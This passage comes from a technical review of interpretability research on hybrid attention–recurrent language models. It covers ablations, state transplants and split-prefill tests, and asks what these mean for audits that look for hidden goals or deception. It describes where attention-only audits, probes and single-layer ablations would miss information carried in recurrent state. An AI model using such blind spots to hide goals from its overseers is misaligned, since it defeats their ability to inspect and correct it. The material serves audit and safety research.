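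Reliance on each pathway also depended on the question. When only attention could carry information from earlier in the text, the model kept 63% of its full accuracy on questions whose answers appeared word for word in the document and 46% on questions whose answers it had to infer. It kept 60% on questions that needed one piece of evidence and 50% on those that needed several. The verbatim and inferred questions make up the whole test set, so the overall figure of 67% (20.2 out of 30.2) should fall between 46% and 63%, but it doesn't. The averaging presumably differs, so the direction of the gaps between question types is more trustworthy than their size.

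That direction is unhelpful for an attention-focused audit if models recognise tests from an overall impression rather than a specific phrase. The gap between 63% and 46% isn't large, and attention still carried much of what the model needed for inferred answers. But the questions were about documents, and none tested whether a model was hiding anything.

Recurrence played a bigger role in a text-based game where an agent has to complete a quest by acting on what it has already observed. The model succeeded in 27.0% of games with both pathways, 6.0% with attention alone, and 2.5% with recurrence alone. Removing the recurrent state therefore reduced the success rate by more than three-quarters, even though attention still had access to the whole history.

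Earlier work had found less use of recurrent memory. In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) limited each kind of layer to roughly the latest 2,048 tokens in hybrids of about 200 million parameters. Perplexity on tokens that depend on distant context hardly changed when they limited the recurrent layers, but rose sharply when they limited attention. This fits the low recurrence-only score in Lee's question answering, but it doesn't test how much the recurrent state carries within the latest 2,048 tokens. It might carry a great deal over that distance, which is longer than many conversations.

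### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Recurrent layers look much more important than attention in Borobia's perplexity results and much less important in Lee's question answering results. Most of the conflict disappears once we distinguish removing a layer from resetting its state. Removing a recurrent layer eliminates everything it does, including combining nearby words, and in Qwen it also removes an MLP. Resetting the state at a boundary removes only the information the layer stored before that point. A layer can be essential for processing the current sentence and still carry little information from a document 84,000 tokens long.

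The tasks differ too. Predicting Wikipedia text depends largely on nearby words, while answering a question about a long document depends on distant ones. Lee and colleagues separated the two effects by removing whole layers from Qwen3.5 and measuring the increase in its loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity.

| Task | Recurrent layers removed | Attention layers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the text of books | +3.7 | +1.3 |
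| Answering retrieval questions | +1.5 | +5.3 |

So the same kind of ablation can make either the recurrent layers or attention look dominant. If the book figures are averages per token, as is usual, perplexity rises about 40-fold without the recurrent layers and about 4-fold without attention. The 40-fold rise is close to Borobia's result for Falcon and far below 35,000, which is another reason not to rely on the Qwen3.5-0.8B figure.

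### Fine-tuning can shift the load

The architecture alone doesn't determine how much a hybrid relies on each pathway. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on 12,000 question-answering examples using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They then repeated the test with each pathway blocked.

| Qwen3.5-4B, question answering | Both pathways | Attention carries the past | Recurrence carries the past |
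|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 30.2% | 20.2% | 5.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.6% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Fine-tuning with the auxiliary loss | 38.5% | 23.7% | 22.8% |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved the model's use of attention but not its use of the recurrent state. The shift was even clearer in the quest game, where success rose from 27.0% to 78.5% with both pathways and from 6.0% to 52.0% with attention alone carrying earlier information, but only from 2.5% to 4.0% with recurrence alone.

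The auxiliary loss is a second training objective that works against this tendency. For each example, the model also makes a pass in which the mask blocks attention to the document while the recurrent state runs through the whole input. The only way to answer correctly on that pass is to use what the state carried. The total loss is:

L = L_SFT + λ L_rec

L_SFT is the ordinary fine-tuning loss, L_rec is the loss on the masked pass, and λ, the weight of the second term, was 0.25. Training with this combined loss raised the recurrence-only score from 5.0% to 22.8%, almost level with attention, for the same total training compute. Extra passes alone don't explain the gain, because a mirror-image loss that blocked the recurrent state instead gave a recurrence-only score of 11.3% and a smaller overall improvement.

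This should worry anyone planning an attention-focused audit. The two fine-tuned models had the same architecture, number of attention layers and training examples, yet the recurrent state carried little information in one and a great deal in the other. A developer could easily adopt the auxiliary loss just to improve performance, without trying to hide anything. It helps especially on long inputs, and it raised Qwen's success on one navigation task from 46% to 73%.

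Knowing which layers a developer fine-tuned isn't enough to predict what the update will do. In their LoRA study, Borobia and colleagues trained only the attention layers of Qwen3.5-0.8B on school mathematics, which raised its score by 10.2 points. Training only the recurrent layers lowered it by 14.8 points. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, training only the attention layers raised the score by 17.2 points, and training only the recurrent layers raised it by 8.6. Training Qwen's attention layers and MLPs together lowered its score by 14.8 points, although each had helped when trained alone. These are single runs on at most 256 test questions, so some of the pattern may be noise.

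Fine-tuning can also weaken the role of attention. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on chain-of-thought, or written-out reasoning, breaks long-range recall in hybrids. Developers routinely train models on such data, so retrieval test results from the base model may not hold for the version they release.

At the other extreme, some hybrids barely use their recurrent part. In *Untangling Component Imbalance in Hybrid Linear Attention Conversion Methods*, Benfeghoul, Delgado and colleagues (2025) studied transformers converted into hybrids after training. Each converted layer combined attention over the latest 64 tokens with linear attention, the recurrent part, over everything earlier. A converted Mistral-7B averaged 65.5% on six standard tests with both parts and 65.6% with the linear part switched off. With only the linear part, it scored 34.8%, about the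 same as with neither.

Those tests used fairly short inputs, which require little long-range memory. But the main cause was the conversion method, which trained the attention and recurrent parts together and let the model ignore the recurrent part. Randomly switching off the attention part during training made the model use both. An auditor couldn't tell from the architecture diagram alone whether a model ignores its recurrent layers or relies heavily on them.

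### Pretraining and the position of attention

The division of work between attention and recurrent layers begins to form in pretraining, when the layers compete to learn the same task. *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained tiny models with two attention layers and two recurrent layers to copy five digits across a gap of 64 or 8,192 blank spaces. To measure each layer's contribution, the researchers replaced its output with the output from a run with a different digit and recorded how far the model's preference for the correct digit fell.

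In ordinary training, the recurrent layers took over the copying. When Shen and colleagues froze the recurrent layers' weights partway through, the attention layers' contribution rose almost at once. Their explanation is that once one layer produces the right answer, little error remains to train the others. If the freeze began before about step 125, the attention layers continued to contribute more than the recurrent layers even after the recurrent layers resumed learning, but if it began later, the recurrent layers took over again.

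A recurrent state can easily hold digits across a stretch of blank spaces, because the blanks add nothing new to store. Ordinary text would displace the digits much faster. Shen and colleagues therefore also pretrained models of 180 million to 1 billion parameters on web text, freezing the recurrent layers for a short initial period. Recall improved at every size. In the 510-million-parameter model, three attention heads became critical for retrieval, compared with one after ordinary training. Attention did the long-range retrieval in both versions, but which heads an auditor would need to study depended on which layers had learned first.

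The position of the attention layers matters too. *Probing Hybrid Language Models for In-Context Recall* describes 340-million-parameter hybrids pretrained with attention at different depths. Placement determined whether a model could recall an item from its context, but scores on standard language-modelling tests barely changed. In the models that could recall the item, probes found that it became readable suddenly at one particular layer, when the model was about to answer. Probes found no such jump in the other models. Two hybrids with similar scores on standard tests can therefore differ in whether their attention retrieves anything, so an auditor has to test this directly.

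*The Effect of Layer Ordering in Hybrid Architectures* (Cooper, Ma et al., 2026) offers a theoretical reason for such differences. Suppose a model reads a list of items, then a number that picks one of them, then a long stretch of filler, and must then output the chosen item. Suppose also that attention can reach back only as far as the length of the list. If an attention layer comes before a recurrent layer, attention can fetch the item as soon as the number appears, and the recurrent state has to carry only that item across the filler. If the recurrent layer comes first, its state has to carry the whole list.

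Cooper and colleagues proved that every order of layers has some task on which it needs less memory than any other order of the same depth. In trained models, the order their theory favoured for one such retrieval task reached perfect accuracy, while the next best stayed below 50%.

The example is a problem for an audit that reads attention weights only when the model acts. By the end of the filler, the model looked up the item long ago and holds it in the recurrent state, so the attention weights at that point would not show it. This applies most clearly to hybrids with a limited attention window, such as RecurrentGemma. A model whose attention covers the whole context could look the item up again, but it doesn't have to.

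### What an auditor can infer from an ablation

If removing the recurrent layers stops a model from behaving deceptively, the auditor learns very little, because the model may no longer be able to write coherent sentences. The result is informative only if unrelated abilities survive and removing a similar number of random layers doesn't have the same effect. Borobia's ablations would fail this test for most behaviours, since they reduced general performance to the level of guessing.

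Cutting the memory works better for this purpose. An auditor could take a planted-behaviour model (one trained to have a known hidden goal), put the cue for that goal in an earlier segment, and block each pathway in turn. If the behaviour disappears when the recurrent state can't cross the boundary, the state was carrying something the behaviour depended on, and an auditor reading only attention weights would miss it. If the behaviour persists, attention was able to carry the cue, though recurrent layers may have processed it first.

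If a behaviour survives when one pathway is blocked, that pathway may still have contributed to it. After training with the auxiliary loss, Lee's model kept 62% of its accuracy when only attention could carry information from earlier input, and 59% when only recurrence could. Those figures add up to more than 100%, which suggests that either pathway could support many of the same answers. In a model like that, a hidden goal might survive blocking either pathway alone, so an auditor who blocked only one could wrongly conclude that it played no part. Blocking both at once is a useful check, because a behaviour that still appears doesn't depend on the earlier cue.

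Any such result describes one checkpoint, the model's weights at one moment in training. Lee's auxiliary loss more than quadrupled the recurrence-only score using small added matrices and 12,000 examples, far less training than a commercial model receives between pretraining and release. So an auditor would have to repeat the cuts on the version that users will run.

Kimi K3.1 Pro may rely more on its recurrent memory than its predecessor K3, because it had further training and uses sparse attention. Lee's auxiliary loss also restricts attention during training, and it made the model rely more on its recurrent state. The effect on K3.1 Pro may be milder, but evidence that K3 makes little use of its recurrent memory still wouldn't be a safe basis for auditing K3.1 Pro.

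## What do recurrent layers contribute to retrieval?

Ablation shows that a hybrid depends on its recurrent layers, but reveals little about what they compute. Two studies from late 2026 used transplants to investigate this for retrieval, the task researchers most often credit to attention. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) found that recurrent layers build the query an attention layer uses to search the context. The other study, by Kale and colleagues, found that some recurrent layers can look up facts in their own state, as mentioned earlier.

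The two studies are about what recurrent layers add to a lookup that attention mostly performs, and neither result means that hybrids can work without attention. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) reports that exact retrieval fell to zero when a model kept its recurrent state from a context but lost the KV cache.

### One entry out of eight

Zeng and colleagues gave several hybrids a dictionary of eight pairs, such as cherry=steel and mango=wood, and asked for the value of one key. They started the reply with "The value of mango is" so that the next token had to be the value. Their main model, Qwen3.5-9B, answered all 100 prompts in the main format correctly.

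Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers, numbered from 0. Every fourth layer, from 3 to 31, is an attention layer, and the other 24 form eight blocks of three recurrent layers. To locate the lookup, Zeng and colleagues deleted everything above a given layer and scored the model's choice among the eight values. Accuracy stayed at chance until they kept layer 19, an attention layer. Keeping that layer raised accuracy two-thirds of the way from chance to the full model's score. The model's score on general knowledge rose gradually as they kept more layers. With just the bottom 24 layers, the model kept 94% of its retrieval score but only 47% of its knowledge score, both measured relative to chance.

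Zeng and colleagues also tested the recurrent blocks in two ways. Without these tests, an auditor would conclude that retrieval happens at layer 19. In the removal test, they set a block's recurrent outputs to zero at every token and left its MLPs running. In the transplant test, they used two prompts with the same dictionary, one asking about "banana" and the other about "ginger", and copied a block's output at the last token from the banana run into the ginger run. The ginger run kept its own text and KV cache.

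| Recurrent block in Qwen3.5-9B | Accuracy after removal | Answers that switched to banana's value after a transplant |
|---|---|---|
| Layers 0–2, at the bottom | 1% | 0% |
| Layers 16–18, just below the lookup | 100% | 99% |

The two methods, removing a block and copying its output, rank the blocks in opposite order. Removing the bottom block destroys retrieval, while removing layers 16 to 18 doesn't reduce accuracy. Copying a block's output at the last token has an effect only for layers 16 to 18, where it makes the model answer a question that isn't in its prompt. This result was almost the same in two other prompt formats, at 97% and 98%.

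Zeng and colleagues describe an Encode–Address circuit made up of the bottom block (Encode) and layers 16 to 18 (Address). When they replaced the Encode block with a linear map that processes each token separately, retrieval stayed at 100%. For this task, the block only has to keep each token's identity available to later layers, which requires no memory of other tokens. It does more in ordinary writing, since the same replacement raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 10.6 to 44.7.

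Most of the damage from removing the Encode block comes from layer 0, whose removal alone cut accuracy to 5%. Borobia and colleagues found that layer 0 was similarly critical in Qwen3.5-0.8B. Such results are hard to interpret because, as Zeng's linear map shows, a recurrent layer can be indispensable for a task that doesn't use its memory.

### How the Address block picks an entry

The Address block works mainly by shaping the query rather than the stored keys. Zeng and colleagues tested this by recomputing the attention at layer 19 with either the query or the keys taken from a run without the block. The right entry received the most attention in only about half of the prompts when they replaced the query, but in all of them when they replaced the keys. Its lead over the other entries, measured in log attention, fell from 5.45 to 1.36 with the replaced query and to 4.80 with the replaced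 keys.

The researchers next traced the query to the recurrent state. They ran the banana and ginger prompts up to the next-to-last token, copied the states of layers 16 to 18 from the banana run into the ginger run, and let the ginger run process its own last token. The model gave banana's value in 99% of cases. Copying the states of the Encode block, or of the block just below the Address block, changed nothing. Keeping the ginger state in layers 16 to 18 but giving those layers the banana run's input at the last token also changed nothing.

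The steps of the lookup are fairly clear. The Address block's state records which key the question is about. At the last token, the block reads this out and adds it to the residual stream. Layer 19 turns the result into a query, finds the matching entry in its KV cache and copies out the value.

The recurrent state needs to hold very little for this, since picking one entry out of eight takes only three bits of information. When Bick and colleagues distilled transformers into hybrids, they cut the recurrent state to an eighth of its size with limited loss once the key attention heads were in place. They inferred that large states mostly compensate for missing attention. That may be right, but even a much smaller state could still have room to specify what attention should retrieve.

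The state also had to hold the key for only a short distance, because the supplied reply repeats "mango" a few tokens before the answer. This helps reconcile Zeng's finding with what Lee and colleagues found when they reset the state. After a reset, the recurrent layers could still build a query from the question, so they probably directed many of the lookups that succeeded when only attention could reach the document. Michalak and Abreu likewise left every recurrent layer running when they removed attention heads.

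Attention weights show an auditor which entry layer 19 looked up, but not why. In the transplant experiment, the weights would show attention on banana's entry even though the question is about ginger. The mismatch is obvious because only one entry is correct, unlike in the earlier example of the coding model and the company name.

A readout audit would do better. The Address block has written its choice into the residual stream by the input to layer 19, and a probe could probably recover it there. The same probe would be much less useful at the last token just after layer 15, the previous attention layer. Swapping the residual stream there didn't change the answer, so any information it held about the key wasn't decisive. The auditor would see that the choice appeared between the two probes, but would have to examine the recurrent layers to learn where it came from.

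### Why removal and transplant disagree

Even if layers 16 to 18 select the entry, the model still answers perfectly without them because the recurrent blocks above them carry a weaker signal of the same kind. When the Address block is missing, layer 19's attention to the right entry drops from 83% to 6%, but two later attention layers, 23 and 27, can still find the entry from the weaker signal.

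Suppose that in the ginger prompt, the Address block adds 10 points to the score for ginger's entry and the later blocks add 2. If we remove the Address block, ginger still leads by 2 points, so the answer is still right. If we instead transplant the block from the banana prompt, banana gets 10 points to ginger's 2, so the answer changes. Removal tests whether the model can do without a component, but an auditor usually cares more about whether the component decides the outcome when it is present, which a transplant tests.

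*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reported something similar in ordinary transformers years earlier. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, another layer compensated. This apparent self-repair occurred even in models trained without dropout.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that no repair takes place. They treat any intervention on a component as a setting of one number, λ, the signed strength of the signal that the component contributes. The response of a downstream unit r then follows a straight line:

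E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the part of the response that doesn't depend on the component, and γ_r is how strongly the unit reacts to the component. This reaction already exists in the intact model, and removing the component only moves the unit to another point on the same line. In tests on four language models, 68 of 81 downstream directions followed this rule.

Zeng's explanation is similar in that the weaker signal is present all along, so nothing new has to switch on when the Address block is gone. On either account, a component can control a behaviour even though removing it seems harmless.

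An auditor who removed one block at a time and checked only the answers would wrongly conclude that layers 16 to 18 are dispensable. Measuring logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) and attention as well would reduce this risk, because both can reveal damage before the answers change. Removing the Address block cut the model's preference for the right value over an alternative from 23.8 to 11.6 logits, and layer 19's attention also fell.

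Testing layers one at a time is even less informative. Copying the output of layer 16, 17 or 18 alone changed no answers, but copying all three together changed nearly every answer.

### From 0.8 to 35 billion parameters

Zeng and colleagues repeated the tests on six Qwen3.5 models.

| Model | Address blocks | Attention layers they direct | Accuracy without them | Answers redirected by transplanting them all |
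|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 1 | 15, 19, 23 | 6% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1 | 15, 19, 23 | 41% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1 | 19, 23, 27 | 94% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | 19, 23, 27 | 92% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 5 | 39, 43, 51, 59 | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 3 | 27, 31, 35 | 34% | 75% |

These figures match averages over the three prompt formats, which explains why Qwen3.5-9B scores 92% here and 100% in the main format.

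In the four smaller models, one recurrent block directs three attention layers, because the first lookup influences the later ones. In the two larger models, the query does not pass from one lookup to the next in this way, so different recurrent blocks direct different attention layers, and no single block can redirect the answer.

Qwen3.5-27B is the hardest case for an auditor. Removing all five Address blocks leaves accuracy at 100%, and transplanting any one of them leaves the answer unchanged. Only transplanting all five together shows that they determine what the model retrieves. An auditor who didn't know which five of the model's 16 recurrent blocks to transplant would have 4,368 combinations to try.

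When Zeng and colleagues transplanted single blocks, the attention of some later layers moved to the other prompt's entry even though the answer stayed the same. An auditor could use these shifts to work out which recurrent blocks feed which lookups, instead of searching blindly. This supports starting with the attention layers, as long as the auditor then traces those lookups back into the recurrent layers.

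Accuracy without the Address blocks rises with model size up to 27 billion parameters, then falls to 34% in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, so the table doesn't show a steady trend that would predict the behaviour of much larger models. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B uses a mixture of experts and only about 3 billion parameters per token, which may explain the drop, but Zeng and colleagues didn't test this. Kimi K3 also uses a mixture of experts and has about 80 times as many parameters.

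### The same computation in another architecture

The Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H families come from different companies and use different recurrent layers. Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite-4.0-H uses Mamba-2. Zeng and colleagues tested whether an Address block from one family would work in the other. Because the families represent information differently, the researchers fitted linear maps to translate between their activations and left both models' weights unchanged.

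They first translated the output of the donor model's Address block and copied it into the receiving model. Then they replaced the receiving model's Address block with the donor's, so the donor's block itself had to process the receiving model's text.

| Donor and receiver | Answers redirected by the donor's output | Receiver's accuracy with its block removed | Accuracy with the donor's block installed |
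|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B to Granite-4.0-H 1B | 98% | 1% | 92% |
| Granite-4.0-H 1B to Qwen3.5-0.8B | 91% | 30% | 95% |
| Qwen3.5-9B to Granite-4.0-H 7B | 99% | 0% | 94% |
| Granite-4.0-H 7B to Qwen3.5-9B | 83% | 35% | 46% |

The first three replacements restored nearly all of the lost accuracy. In those same cases, a plain linear map or a donor block with its recurrent outputs zeroed reached at most 28%. The recovery therefore depended on the recurrent computation itself.

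The fourth replacement mostly failed. Granite-4.0-H 7B has two Address blocks, each directing a different attention layer, and Qwen3.5-9B relies mainly on one. To stop Qwen's later layers from compensating, Zeng and colleagues also read its answer directly after layer 19, where the intact model scored only 75%. In that test, the two Granite blocks recovered about a quarter of the gap between 35% and 75%.

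The results for Granite-4.0-H 7B also show that attention weights can mislead. Transplanting only the first of its Address blocks moved the first lookup, at layer 25, to the other prompt's entry. But the answer changed in only 3% to 6% of cases, because the second lookup, at layer 35, still used the original query. An auditor who checked attention only at layer 25 would have predicted the wrong answer nearly every time.

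The transfer is encouraging for interpretability research. If independently trained hybrids build queries so similarly, a method for reading queries in one family might need only a translation step to work in another. But the evidence covers only looking up an entry in a list, and a query that served a hidden goal might not translate as well.

### The ball, Alice and the garden

In Zeng's task, the question contains the key. Kale and colleagues studied questions where the model has to work out the key. Suppose the text says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the garden. A model asked where the ball is must first find the name Alice, which isn't in the question, and then use it to find the garden.

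The main test copies the residual stream vector at the last token from one story into another. In the first story, the ball belongs to Alice, and row 14 of a list gives her location as the office. The second story asks about a pen, and the correct answer is the bedroom. In this story, Alice is in the garden, Bob is in the kitchen (listed in row 14), and Carol is in the hall. The model's answer after the copy shows what the vector contained.

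| What the copied vector contains | The place that should gain |
|---|---|
| The finished answer from the first story | Office |
| The name Alice | Garden |
| A pointer to row 14 | Kitchen |
| None of these | No place in particular; the hall serves as a baseline |

Kale and colleagues define the key effect as the rise in the garden's logit minus the rise in the hall's:

κ = Δℓ(garden) − Δℓ(hall)

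Subtracting the hall removes any change that affects all places equally. Most experiments used arbitrary codes and numbers instead of the names and places, and each test used 200 stories. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B, κ peaked at 1.13, so the transplant roughly tripled the odds of the answer the key pointed to, relative to the baseline.

That peak came at the input to layer 40, the last attention layer. Above layer 40, the key effect disappeared and the finished answer from the first story replaced it. Kale and colleagues found the same order in all twelve models they tested, both hybrids and transformers. The key was always most effective just below the layer that did most to turn it into an answer.

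The attention heads at that layer accounted for nearly all of the transplant's effect. For each of three hybrids, the researchers used separate examples to choose eight of the layer's 32 heads, then changed only those heads' outputs, as the transplant would have changed them.

| Model | Share of the key effect from eight heads | Share left when no head in the layer could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | about 100% | about 0% |
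| Granite-4.0-H-Micro | 69–75% | about 0% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 93–96% | 36–39% |

The chosen heads outperformed every random set of eight heads. In Nemotron-3-Nano-30B, part of the effect remained because a higher attention layer could still use the key. Kale and colleagues also tested whether the heads were just passing along an answer from the first story. Replacing the heads' outputs with their outputs from the first story removed most of the key effect, so the heads must have looked up the key in the second story's facts.

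This strongly supports inspecting attention. The first lookup may be visible there too. In all five hybrids that alternate attention and recurrent layers, a probe could read the name much more easily after an attention layer than before it, even though few of their layers are attention layers. An auditor who followed both lookups could plausibly reconstruct the path from the ball to Alice to the garden.

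Recurrent layers help carry the name between the two lookups. Kale and colleagues tested this by taking two versions of the first story that differed only in whether the key was Alice or Bob, and swapping the outputs of selected recurrent layers between them. In Granite-4.0-H-Micro, swapping one layer's output cut the lookup of Alice to 18% of its normal strength, while swapping a comparison layer's output left it intact. In Nemotron-H-8B, swapping the outputs of three layers cut it to 10%, while swapping those of three comparison layers cut it to 72%.

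The result for Nemotron-H-8B is less clear-cut than it looks from those numbers. The comparison layers shifted the lookup towards Bob almost as much as the selected layers did, so the name was probably spread over many recurrent layers. Some selected layers were also below the attention layer where the name first became readable, and others were above it. The experiment therefore shows that the selected layers' outputs affected the key, but not which layer computed it.

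An auditor who used only a probe would be misled about when the key matters. Just above the layer that turned the key into an answer, probes still identified the key in 62% to 86% of stories, compared with 33% for guessing. But in hybrids with no attention layers above that point, the transplant showed that the key no longer had any usable effect there.

### Retrieval after the last attention layer

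Nemotron-H-8B has five recurrent layers above its last attention layer. The residual stream normally contains the answer before it reaches them. To test whether these layers also retrieve information, Kale and colleagues swapped facts in the layers' recurrent states.

The question in the test prompt is where Alice's ball is, and the correct answer is the garden. The researchers also wrote two prompts with a question about Carol's cup, which is in the hall. In one, Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen. In the other, their places are swapped. At the last token of the test prompt, the researchers replaced the states of the top recurrent layers with those from each cup prompt in turn. They left the question and the residual stream from the layers below unchanged.

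Swapping the facts should favour the kitchen if the recurrent layers look up Alice in their own state, and should make no difference if they only pass along an answer from earlier layers. The swap favoured the kitchen in four of the seven hybrids.

| Model | Recurrent layers above the last attention layer | Change in the odds of kitchen against garden |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-H-8B | 5 | ×2.7 |
| Granite-4.0-H-Small | 4 | ×1.7 |
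| Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 | 8 | ×1.5 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 4 | ×1.3 |
| Nemotron-H-47B | 5 | none detected |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 4 | none detected |
| RecurrentGemma-9B | 2 | none detected |

The controls make it unlikely that a general disturbance explains the effect. In Nemotron-H-8B, swapping two places unrelated to the question changed the odds of the right answer by only 1.06. When the researchers moved facts to different rows but kept each person's place the same, the model's answer still depended more on the person than on the row. So the recurrent layers retrieve a fact by its key, much as attention does.

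These lookups rarely decide the answer in normal operation. If the garden starts out 20 times as likely as the kitchen, a 2.7-fold shift still leaves it about 7 times as likely. Exchanging the facts lowered Nemotron-H-8B's accuracy by only 2.8 percentage points. But when Kale and colleagues removed the garden's initial advantage by skipping the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the exchange made the kitchen the top answer in an extra 22% of stories in Nemotron-H-8B and 11% in Granite-4.0-H-Small, though only 1.4% in Nemotron-3-Nano-30B.

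Another test suggests that the layers above the last attention layer mostly have a minor influence. When the researchers replaced these layers' recurrent outputs with their averages over other prompts, accuracy fell from 69.8% to 67.3%. Setting the outputs to zero lowered it to 50.7%, so an auditor who used zeroing would greatly overestimate how much the model relies on these layers.

An auditor can't tell from a model's design whether it does this kind of late retrieval. RecurrentGemma-9B unsurprisingly shows no effect, since its state is a simple vector with no separate keys to match. But Nemotron-H-47B and Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 show no effect either, even though they use Mamba-2 layers like the four models that do. NVIDIA made Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 by pruning and distilling the 12B version, and the smaller model looks up facts in its top recurrent layers while its parent doesn't. A clean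 result for a parent model is therefore weak evidence about models distilled from it.

Cooper and colleagues found related behaviour in small hybrids they trained from scratch on a recall task. Attention contributed the most to performance. In the best model, which had two attention layers below a stack of recurrent layers, the answer became gradually easier to decode across the recurrent layers. A similar model with three attention layers showed no such increase and performed worse. Easier decoding doesn't prove that the recurrent layers retrieved anything, but it is consistent with them helping after attention has finished.

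An audit that takes its last reading at the final attention layer misses any retrieval that happens later, but the auditor can easily reduce this problem by adding a reading at the top of the model. That reading would show that the kitchen had gained support, though not which state the gain came from. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 end with an attention layer, so they have no recurrent layers above the last reading.

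Recurrent layers lower in the stack might look up facts the same way. Kale and colleagues tested only the top ones because no attention layer above them could have done the retrieval instead. If lower layers do it too, the retrieved fact would reach the next attention layer through the residual stream, and no attention weight would indicate its source.

### Short lists and one-word answers

Both studies use artificial lists with a single correct answer and intervene mainly at the last token before that answer. The transplants are unusually clean because the two prompts can match token for token except for the key, and the researchers know exactly where the answer will appear. Neither condition holds in a long conversation with an agent.

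The type of answer matters too. Late retrieval in Nemotron-H-8B was strong for places such as "garden" and undetectable for ordinary room numbers. Using single-token numbers barely changed this, so answer length doesn't explain the difference, and Kale and colleagues don't know what does. They also excluded models that answered fewer than 60% of the questions correctly, including two versions of Zamba2, so the results describe only hybrids that could do the task.

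The prompts were also short, with eight dictionary entries in one study and 17 facts in the other. *Physics of Language Models* suggests that recurrent layers learn long-range recall so slowly that even much longer training wouldn't let them replace attention beyond a few thousand tokens. Late retrieval may therefore weaken in long contexts. This limit affects the Address block less, because it can build a query from the latest question however far back the answer is.

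*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) compared models' answers on other retrieval tasks with the predictions of three known retrieval mechanisms. In RecurrentGemma-2B and Granite-4.0-H 1B, nearly half of the answers fitted none of them. This could reflect a mechanism nobody has described, or the errors of small models.

The models in the two main studies all have public weights and at most 47 billion parameters. None of the tasks involved deception or a hidden goal. In every prompt, the question gave the model an open reason to look something up, so the researchers knew in advance which key to search for in the recurrent state. An auditor looking for a hidden goal wouldn't know the key.

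## Which layers carry instructions, persona and refusal?

The experiments so far mostly asked models to report facts. A hidden goal would work more like a standing instruction, which shapes every answer whether or not anyone asks about it. Two papers from September 2026 studied behaviour closer to that. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) tested whether a hybrid follows an instruction through its KV cache or its recurrent state. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) looked for the layers that make a hybrid refuse harmful requests.

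### Keeping the cache or the state

Afendulev and colleagues split each prompt into a context c, which contains something like a dictionary or an instruction, and a question. After reading the context, a hybrid holds a KV cache K(c) and a set of recurrent states m(c). Their method, split-prefill, then has the model read the question in one of three conditions:

- both: K(c) and m(c), as in normal use
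- cache only: K(c), with every recurrent state set to zero
- state only: m(c), with an empty KV cache

Every layer processes the question normally, so any difference between conditions comes from what the model carried over from the context.

The experiments used four tasks. The first two tested exact retrieval. In one, the model had to give the value of a key in a dictionary of 15 to 30 entries, and in the other, the item at a given position in a short list. In the third task, the context included an instruction to answer only in a certain language, followed by a question in English. In the fourth, the context included a description of a persona, such as a pirate or a detective, followed by a neutral question. Software identified the language of each answer in the third task, and another model, Qwen2.5-72B, judged whether each answer in the fourth fitted the persona.

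| Task | Qwen3.5-4B: both | State only | Cache only | Falcon-H1-3B: both | State only | Cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionary lookup | 100% | 0% | 89% | 100% | 0% | 64% |
| List position | 100% | 0% | 98% | 96% | 0% | 83% |
| Requested language | 97% | 70% | 1% | 94% | 79% | 1% |
| Persona | 69% | 49% | 14% | 71% | 28% | 6% |

Exact retrieval works only through the cache, and following the language instruction works almost only through the state. Persona scores are 3 to 5 times higher with the state alone than with the cache alone. This split is less clear-cut, especially in Falcon-H1-3B, where the two scores add up to 34%, less than half of the full score. Much of that model's persona therefore depends on having both.

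Falcon-H1 is a parallel hybrid with attention heads in every layer. An auditor who inspected all of them would still miss the pathway that carried the language instruction.

In Qwen3.5-4B, Afendulev and colleagues also tried keeping only the lower half of one pathway. Retrieval failed when the model kept only the lower attention layers' cache, even with its full recurrent state. This fits Zeng and colleagues' finding that lookups in the larger Qwen3.5-9B, which also has 32 layers, took place at layers 19, 23 and 27, all in the upper half. Language and persona, however, needed the recurrent state of both the upper and lower layers.

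### Seven more hybrids

The researchers repeated the tests on seven other models. Retrieval with the state alone stayed at zero in all of them except Falcon-H1-34B, which scored 2% on the list task. The behavioural results varied more.

| Model | Language: state only | Language: cache only | Persona: state only | Persona: cache only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62% | 1% | 63% | 8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 83% | 8% | 66% | 31% |
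| Falcon-H1-7B | 61% | 5% | 25% | 29% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 41% | 25% | 18% | 33% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 77% | 0% | 80% | 14% |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 72% | 1% | 94% | 8% |
| Jamba2-3B | 55% | 7% | 75% | 36% |

The language result is in the same direction in every model. The results for Kimi-Linear-48B are the most relevant to Kimi K3 because both are Moonshot AI models with the same type of recurrent layer, although K3 is newer and almost 60 times as large.

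In the two larger Falcon models, the cache carries more of the persona than the state does. Falcon-H1-34B also follows the language instruction fairly often with only the cache. In both the Qwen and Falcon families, the largest model has the highest cache-only scores, which could mean that attention carries more of this information as models grow. But the tests on those two models used a single random seed, and the trend is based on three sizes per family.

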